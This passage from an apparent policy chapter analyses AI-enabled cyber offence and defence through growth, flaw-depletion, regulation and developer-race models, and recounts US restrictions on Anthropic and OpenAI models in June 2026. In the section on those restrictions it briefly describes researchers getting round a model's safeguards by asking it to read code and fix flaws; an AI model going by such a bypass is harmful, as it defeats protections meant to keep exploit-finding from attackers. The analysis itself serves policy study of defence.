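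Nagaraj and Lee, economists at the US Federal Reserve writing in a personal capacity, describe a contest in which early differences can grow. They distinguish temporary defences, such as detection, from lasting ones, such as permanently removing a dangerous permission from an AI agent. Detection has to keep up with attackers, so its cost rises as they improve. If attackers' capability grows at rate g and the defender discounts future costs at rate r, the total cost of detection is its initial yearly cost divided by r − g. At a discount rate of 10% and an initial cost of 1 a year, the total is 10 if attackers don't improve, 20 if they improve by 5% a year, and 100 if they improve by 9%. If they improve by 10% or more, no finite budget is enough. Removing the permission costs the same however fast attackers improve.

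Many systems must keep some dangerous permissions, so defenders also harden what remains. Hardening keeps getting cheaper relative to detection only if more capable attackers expose no new weaknesses. Otherwise, its cost advantage levels off.

The equations for capability and hardening also explain when attackers' advantage compounds. If the attackers' basic growth rate is 2 and the other constants are all 1, they are

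da/dt = a(2e^(−P) − 1) and dP/dt = 1 − a,

where a is attackers' capability and P is the amount of hardening. Capability shrinks once P is above 0.69, because attacks no longer repay the effort of improving. But if a rises above 1 first, attackers open new weaknesses faster than defenders can close the old ones. Hardening then declines and capability grows without limit.

| Attackers' starting capability | No initial hardening | Initial hardening of 0.2 |
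|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Attackers pull ahead | Attackers pull ahead |
| 0.5 | Attackers pull ahead | Defenders contain them |

Here a head start in hardening and a limit on attackers' initial capability improve the long-run result only when combined. If attackers start at 0.45 instead, either measure is enough, and adding the other has no further long-run effect. Interactions can therefore be very large near the point where one side starts to pull ahead, and a small difference in starting position can change their sign.

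Bono's model and Nagaraj and Lee's differ because each side in Bono's stops investing when more AI is no longer worth the cost, while in Nagaraj and Lee's, capability speeds up its own growth. Nagaraj and Lee's attackers invest by a fixed rule rather than by choice. The chapter's values are illustrative, and its growth rate for attackers has not been estimated from data. These models show how an early lead could last, but not how likely it is to last.

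*Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* also models how good and bad habits spread. In its game, an attacker expects a net loss from attacking a defended target if the defence works with a probability above 1 − (cost of attack)/(benefit of success). If an attack costs 4 and success brings 10, the threshold is 60%. Access limits that raised the cost to 5 would lower the threshold to 50%, so a weaker defence would be enough to make attacking unprofitable.

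The game then lets organisations copy others that do better. If any organisation can meet any other, attackers and defenders coexist under a wide range of conditions. Secure behaviour takes over under many more conditions when each organisation sits on a 100-by-100 grid and deals only with its four neighbours, where defenders form clusters that spread. An early-access programme might start such a cluster in a group of closely connected firms.

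The game's grid is a poor model of the internet, where an attacker can reach targets anywhere. Each organisation in the game can be an attacker as well as a defender, so an attacker surrounded by successful defenders may copy them, but a real criminal group has less reason to copy a hospital.

In one simulation, organisations stopped defending themselves once attacks became unprofitable. Attackers had no reason to return, because an attack cost 0.8 and brought only 0.7 even against an undefended target. If defence were the only thing making attacks unprofitable, attacks would resume once organisations stopped defending. The simulated lapse is also hard to reconcile with the paper's stated payoffs, under which defending is better than not defending even if nobody attacks. The simulation is therefore better evidence that organisations could stop defending than that they are likely to.

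### Whether repairs use up the flaws

A temporary lead over attackers has the most lasting value if software has a limited number of flaws and defenders can remove most of them before attackers catch up. War on the Rocks makes the optimistic case that defenders will eventually find every flaw that can be found, leaving attackers nothing to exploit.

Majumdar and Chavan prove a version of this for a fixed set of possible attacks. They assume that testing always has some chance of finding each remaining weakness, that every repair works, and that later updates don't undo the repairs. Even then, finding every weakness can take a long time. If there are 1,000 weaknesses and each round of testing has a 1% chance of finding each one, defenders find half of them in about 69 rounds, but need up to 991 rounds to be 95% sure of having found them all.

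Defenders remove weaknesses much faster when each repair fixes a whole family of them. If each round tests one of the 1,000 weaknesses at random and each repair fixes only that weakness, finding them all takes about 7,500 rounds on average. If the weaknesses fall into 100 equal families and each repair fixes an entire family, clearing them takes about 520 rounds. Access to a strong model and a programme to redesign unsafe code could therefore support each other, since each discovery would remove more weaknesses.

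If new features keep adding weaknesses, defenders can eventually deal with any particular weakness but never be completely secure. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, an early-access window removes 80, and defenders then fix half of the remaining flaws each year. An attacker has a 5% chance of finding each flaw and needs only one. The next table gives the chance that the attacker finds at least one flaw after two years of these fixes.

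| Program | Without the window | With the window |
|---|---|---|
| No new flaws | 0.723 | 0.226 |
| 50 new flaws a year | 0.994 | 0.983 |

The window leaves the program with 20 fewer flaws in both cases. Only five remain if no new flaws arrive, so the attacker will probably find none, but 80 remain if new ones do arrive, and the attacker will almost certainly find one. Defenders who want the window to have lasting value must also slow the arrival of new flaws, for example by checking code before they release it, as Saxe recommends.

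The early-access programmes offer some evidence that flaws run out. Garrity and the OpenSSH team noticed that separate searchers sometimes find the same flaws, which would rarely happen if the supply were practically unlimited. But people with similar tools probably look in similar places, so these cases may only show that the flaws that are easiest to find are limited.

The Firefox results suggest the opposite, because Mythos Preview found far more flaws there than Claude Opus 4.6 had. Many of the extra flaws were probably in the code during the first search, so the difference is weak evidence of how fast new code adds flaws. But it suggests that the supply of flaws depends on the model searching for them. A program may have few flaws left that one model can find but hundreds that its successor can. Nagaraj and Lee's equations represent this effect as growing capability opening new weaknesses.

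Microsoft's totals don't settle whether the supply of flaws is running out. Its October batch of fixes was so large that there was no sign of this by then, but the number of fixes rises with the amount of searching as well as with the number of flaws.

Developers could separate these explanations by repeatedly scanning an old, unchanged version of a program with the same model. If new findings became rare, the model would be running out of flaws it can find. Scanning the code added since then would show how quickly new flaws arrive, and scanning the old version with a newer model would show how many flaws the first model had missed. If newer models keep finding many more, one early-access window will protect a program only until attackers get the next model. Defenders will then need another window each time a much more capable model appears.

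## Whether developers and regulators respond in ways that help or harm

AI developers and regulators also change their behaviour when a measure comes into force. A developer may spend less on safety because the law has made another firm responsible for it, or release a model early because a rival has held one back. A regulator may impose a restriction after a scare and lift it three weeks later. These responses can increase or cancel the effect of a bundle of measures.

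### How a weak safety standard can backfire

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model two firms that work on the same product. A general-purpose developer, or "generalist", builds an AI system, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The game runs as follows:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the generalist's system, for the specialist's finished product, or for both.
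2. The firms agree how to split the revenue.
3. The generalist builds the system to some level of safety.
4. The specialist raises that level or leaves it as it is. If either firm walks away, neither earns anything.

In the simplest version, each unit of safety in the finished product brings in one unit of revenue, and raising safety by x costs a firm x². Suppose the firms split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each firm adds 0.25 units of safety, because beyond that point the extra cost exceeds its half of the extra revenue. The product reaches a safety level of 0.5, and each firm earns 0.1875.

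If the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, just below the 0.5 it reaches without the rule, the generalist can stop building in safety because the specialist has to make up the difference. Doing so costs the specialist 0.240 and its half of the revenue is 0.245, so it stays in the market with almost no profit. The generalist loses 0.005 in revenue but saves 0.0625 in costs, so it stops building in safety, and the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

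Safety can fall further. If the firms split revenue equally, any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the specialist lowers safety to the level of the standard. A lower standard changes nothing, and a higher one raises safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some range of standards lowers safety whenever both firms get a share of the revenue. The range is wider when the generalist's share is larger.

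A duty that falls only on the organisations using an AI system, such as liability for breaches, might weaken developers' built-in safeguards in the same way.

### Whether two standards reinforce each other

Laufer and colleagues also show that imposing standards on both firms can raise safety and profits together. In their example, the generalist must reach 0.5 and the specialist must reach 1. The next table adds the two cases where only one of these standards applies, calculated with their formulas and again assuming an equal split.

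| Standards in force | Generalist builds to | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Generalist only | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Specialist only | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Both | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Both firms earn more in the last row than in the first, but they cannot reach that outcome on their own. The specialist could promise to bring the product up to 1 if the generalist built to 0.5. But once the generalist had done so, the specialist would earn most by adding only 0.25, as in the second row. Regulation acts as a commitment device by making the promise binding. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some firms ask for regulation.

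Using both standards is better than no regulation, but their interaction effect on safety is negative. The generalist's standard alone adds 0.25 to safety and the specialist's alone adds 0.5, but together they add only 0.5, so the interaction is −0.25. Adding the generalist's standard to the specialist's spreads the cost more evenly but does not make the product safer.

In this version of the game, the interaction is positive only when one standard stops the other from lowering safety. A standard of 0.38 on the specialist alone lowers safety from 0.5 to 0.38. Adding a standard of 0.25 on the generalist, which would have no effect alone, brings safety back to 0.5. The interaction is +0.12, but safety is no higher than it would be without regulation, so a positive interaction is not enough to justify a bundle.

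A second example has three specialists and products that differ in performance as well as safety. A standard of 1.2 on the specialists alone lowers the total safety of the three products, because two of the products would have exceeded it anyway. A standard of 0.8 on the generalist alone slightly raises the safety of all three. Applying both standards keeps that gain and also improves the least safe product.

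Laufer and colleagues do not calculate an interaction here, but the order of their results shows that it is positive. The interaction equals the gain from adding the specialists' standard to the generalist's, plus the loss that the specialists' standard causes on its own, and both are above zero. A single standard for very different users will often be too weak for some of them, so this case may be closer to real regulation than the game with one specialist.

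### When developers will not slow down by themselves

The generalist in that game has no competitors, whereas *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race between developers. In each round, a developer either takes safety precautions or skips them. Skipping them saves money and makes the developer s times as fast, but exposes it to a setback that wipes out its gains. A developer that skips them throughout has a setback with probability p_r. The first to finish wins a prize, which developers share if they tie. Over time, developers copy those that do better.

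If both developers skip precautions, they finish races s times as fast but keep only a share 1 − p_r of the prizes. When the prize is close and much larger than the earnings along the way, precautions are therefore better for developers as a group if p_r is above 1 − 1/s.

Careful conduct is not necessarily better for the individual developer, however. A careful developer gets half the prize against another careful one and nothing against a careless one. A careless developer gets the whole prize against a careful rival and half against another careless one. Across both kinds of rival, that is three times as much, before counting its speed. Careful conduct therefore spreads without outside pressure only if p_r is above 1 − 1/(3s).

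If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers are careful anyway. Below 33%, they are better off as a group if they all hurry. Between the two, they would all gain from being careful but are not, so outside pressure is needed. More competitors widen this range because it becomes more likely that at least one will cut corners and win.

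The group in this calculation is the developers alone. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, supports concentrating on them because many of the most severe risks of advanced AI may fall first on its developers and immediate users. That is less true when criminals use a model to break into hospitals. If each setback also harms outsiders as much as it harms the developer, the lower threshold falls from 33% to 17%, and some of the hurry that looked beneficial becomes harmful.

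The results also change when the prize is far off and developers depend mainly on what they earn in each round. The chance of getting caught then matters more than speed. Developers may even be too cautious, and Han and colleagues find that less monitoring would leave them better off in that case.

### Rewards and sanctions

A follow-up, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), models careful developers that can influence their rivals. They can punish a careless rival by slowing it down, for example by reporting it to the authorities, or reward a careful one by speeding it up, for example by sharing staff or knowledge. Either action also slows the developer that takes it.

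Sanctions can work even when they slow the developer that imposes them. Suppose again that careless developers are 1.5 times as fast, and that the race takes a careful developer 100 rounds. By the formulas in the 2020 paper, a sanction that cuts a careless rival's speed by three-quarters lowers the upper threshold from 78% to about 56%, even if the developer imposing it has to stop its own work. A sanction that stops the rival completely lowers the threshold to 33%, so outside pressure is no longer needed anywhere in the middle range.

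A reward helps only if it speeds up the recipient by more than it slows the giver. A reward that doubles a careful rival's speed and halves the giver's lowers the threshold to 67%.

However, strong sanctions can over-regulate. If they are easy to impose and very effective, they also suppress fast development when the risk is below 33% and developers as a group would do better without precautions. Rewards do not have this effect, because developers that accept rewards without giving any do better than those that give them. Once the givers have disappeared, developers race as they would without rewards. Han and colleagues therefore prefer rewards when the risk is unknown, and sanctions when it is clearly high, as with new aircraft or medical products.

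They also test rewards and sanctions together. In a population that contains both developers that reward and developers that punish, careless conduct is about as common as with sanctions alone, because developers that punish also accept rewards without giving any. The interaction thus cancels almost everything that rewards would have achieved on their own. This may not hold for rewards from a government, which does not compete in the race.

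### What one developer's delay does to its rivals

Holding an AI model back for a defender-first window counts as a slow, careful strategy in these race models. Suppose two developers each need 12 months to build a model, the first to release it wins a prize of 100, and a window adds six months. A developer that skips the window has a 50% chance of a setback in which it loses everything it has won. The table shows one developer's expected gain per month of the race.

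| | Rival holds its model back | Rival releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds its model back | 2.78 | 0 |
| Developer releases at once | 4.17 | 2.08 |

Releasing at once is better for a developer whatever its rival does, although both would gain more if both held back. Shortening the window does little to reduce the temptation to skip it. A three-month window makes a developer that skips it 1.25 times as fast, which lowers the upper threshold only from 78% to 73%. The threshold stays above 67% however short the window is, because even a tiny lead wins the whole prize.

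The result changes if the second developer to release can still earn money. If the first gets 60 and the second gets 40, holding back is better whatever the rival does. A developer whose customers stay through a delay can therefore afford to hold back for a length of time that would ruin it in a winner-takes-all market.

A 50% chance of ruin for the developer is also very high when a release mainly endangers other people. If the developer's own risk is 10%, both developers prefer to release at once, and both are better off when they both do. The only reason for a window is then the harm to outsiders.

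Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that the developer in their release game can choose a shorter window than is best for society, because it counts its own cost of delay. They leave competition between developers for later work, but competition would presumably raise the cost of each week's delay and shorten the window further.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some evidence of how people behave in such races. Volunteers played in pairs in a game with the same basic structure. An unsafe move took a player forward 1.5 steps, and a safe move took them forward one. The maximum risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

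The researchers predicted that people would be safer at 90% than at 60%, and that those who disliked risk would be safer throughout, but neither prediction held. In a later, unplanned analysis, the best predictor of an unsafe move was that the opponent had just made one, which raised the odds by more than 80%. Players who were ahead tended to be safer, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. The tendency also seemed to reverse for players who had just made an unsafe move.

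If developers behave like these volunteers, a delay by one could encourage another to hold back, and one early release could lead to a series of others. But volunteers playing for small sums are weak evidence of how companies with billions at stake would behave, and the main findings need a new experiment designed to test them.

### The case for coordinated timing

A rival's release can also harm defenders by giving attackers a substitute model. In the earlier example of complements, defenders with faster deployment have a 0.693 chance of a head start if attackers need a year on average to find a substitute. Suppose a rival responds to the window by publishing a comparable open-weight model, which takes four months on average. The attackers' substitution rate rises from 1 to 4 a year, and the defenders' chance of a head start falls to 0.384.

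Developers could prevent this by agreeing to hold back for the same period. As in that example, slowing attackers helps fast defenders more than slow ones, so coordinated timing and defensive investment are complements here. The agreement would also relieve each developer's fear of losing the prize. But in the winner-takes-all table, either developer could raise its gain from 2.78 to 4.17 by breaking the agreement, so it needs a way to be made binding, as the specialist's promise to the generalist does.

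Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) report in *The Next Mythos Moments* that leading AI companies have raised the possibility of a coordinated slowdown but acknowledged that none of them can bring one about alone.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between developers on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The first was the only step Anthropic committed to taking alone, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. Later that month six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

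The steps that companies have accepted so far slow them less than a delay would, as the race models would predict. However, a company that is ahead may have another motive for proposing that everyone slow down, since it would keep its lead.

### The American restrictions of June 2026

The release models assume that whoever sets a window keeps to it. In Commey's baseline case, the best window lasts about 21 months, during which rivals would probably release several new AI models. Events in the United States in June 2026 suggest that such a promise would be hard to keep.

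Early that month, the White House issued an executive order on vetting the most advanced AI models before release. The Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) describes a framework under which developers could voluntarily let the government examine a model's national security risks for up to 30 days.

On 12 June, less than two weeks later, the Commerce Department blocked foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said this forced it to withdraw both from all users, only days after unveiling them. According to Anthropic, researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model find and potentially exploit software flaws. Riegler and colleagues add that, as Anthropic understood it, the method was essentially to ask the model to read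 a program's code and fix any flaws. Anthropic objected that the flaws found were relatively simple and that other public models could find them without a workaround.

On 26 June OpenAI said that, at the administration's request, it would temporarily limit its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to government-approved customers. Four days later the government lifted the order against Anthropic. Riegler and colleagues report that researchers at CAISI had tested the safeguards and judged them "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic had to meet conditions on detecting security risks, helping to develop standards and reporting malicious activity. Fable 5 became widely available, but Mythos 5 returned only for selected American organisations with government approval. Leicht and Phillips-Robins write that officials lifted the restrictions on both companies at the end of June.

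The 18-day block was closer to the embargo in Landolt and colleagues' game than to a defender-first window, because Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone. In the game, the embargo gives defenders no advantage. Only the later arrangement for Mythos 5, which limited access to approved organisations, resembles a defender-first window. The block also applied to only one developer at first, since OpenAI announced its limits two weeks later. Restricting a single company does not reduce its rivals' temptation to release.

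### What a window is worth if nobody can rely on it

Commey's head-start formula can be used to estimate the harm from such reversals. Suppose officials or the developer could change their minds at any time and end a one-year window early, and that without the one-year limit the window would last six months on average. This adds 2 per year to the rate at which defenders can lose their opportunity. The attackers still need a year on average to find a substitute.

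| Chance of a head start | Window certain to last a year | Window may end early |
|---|---|---|
| Slow defenders (μ = 0.5) | 0.259 | 0.139 |
| Faster defenders (μ = 2.5) | 0.693 | 0.453 |

Investing in faster deployment raises the chance by 0.434 if the window is certain but by only 0.314 if it is not. A reliable commitment and defensive investment are therefore complements, with an interaction of +0.120. The real difference could be larger, because the table uses the same level of defensive investment in both cases. A hospital that must hire staff and rewrite its procedures to use a model has less reason to do so if it may lose access in a few weeks.

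A completely rigid policy would also have been a mistake. The government lifted the June order after tests gave it new information, and a fixed one-year order would have kept Fable 5 from defenders long after that. Officials could instead commit in advance to which test results would trigger a restriction, who would keep access during it, and what would end it. Defenders could then plan for the likely outcomes, and developers would know what they had to show.

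Leicht and Phillips-Robins criticise the existing process because its standards are unknown, its rules are obscure and its legal authority is contested. They see a danger of overreaction as well as neglect. After the first alarm over Claude Mythos Preview, the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett called for a system like the one for new drugs, in which developers would have to prove that a model is safe before releasing it. Leicht and Phillips-Robins prefer to start with voluntary reviews through CAISI, then move to legislation.

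They also expect an unpredictable process to discourage openness. A developer that discovers dangerous biological capabilities in its next model may hesitate to tell the government if the likely response is a ban. Suppose the developer gains 1 unit of value in goodwill by reporting the discovery and loses 10 units if a ban follows. It will then stay silent if it thinks reporting raises the chance of a ban by more than 10 percentage points.

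Voluntary reporting and a broad power to ban models could therefore conflict, even if each would be useful alone. The loss would be greatest in biology because, as Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out, defences such as vaccines and equipment stockpiles take a long time to prepare. They think a few weeks' warning may have been enough for companies like Mozilla, which can patch their own software. But slow repairs in open-source projects suggest that many other software defenders need far longer.
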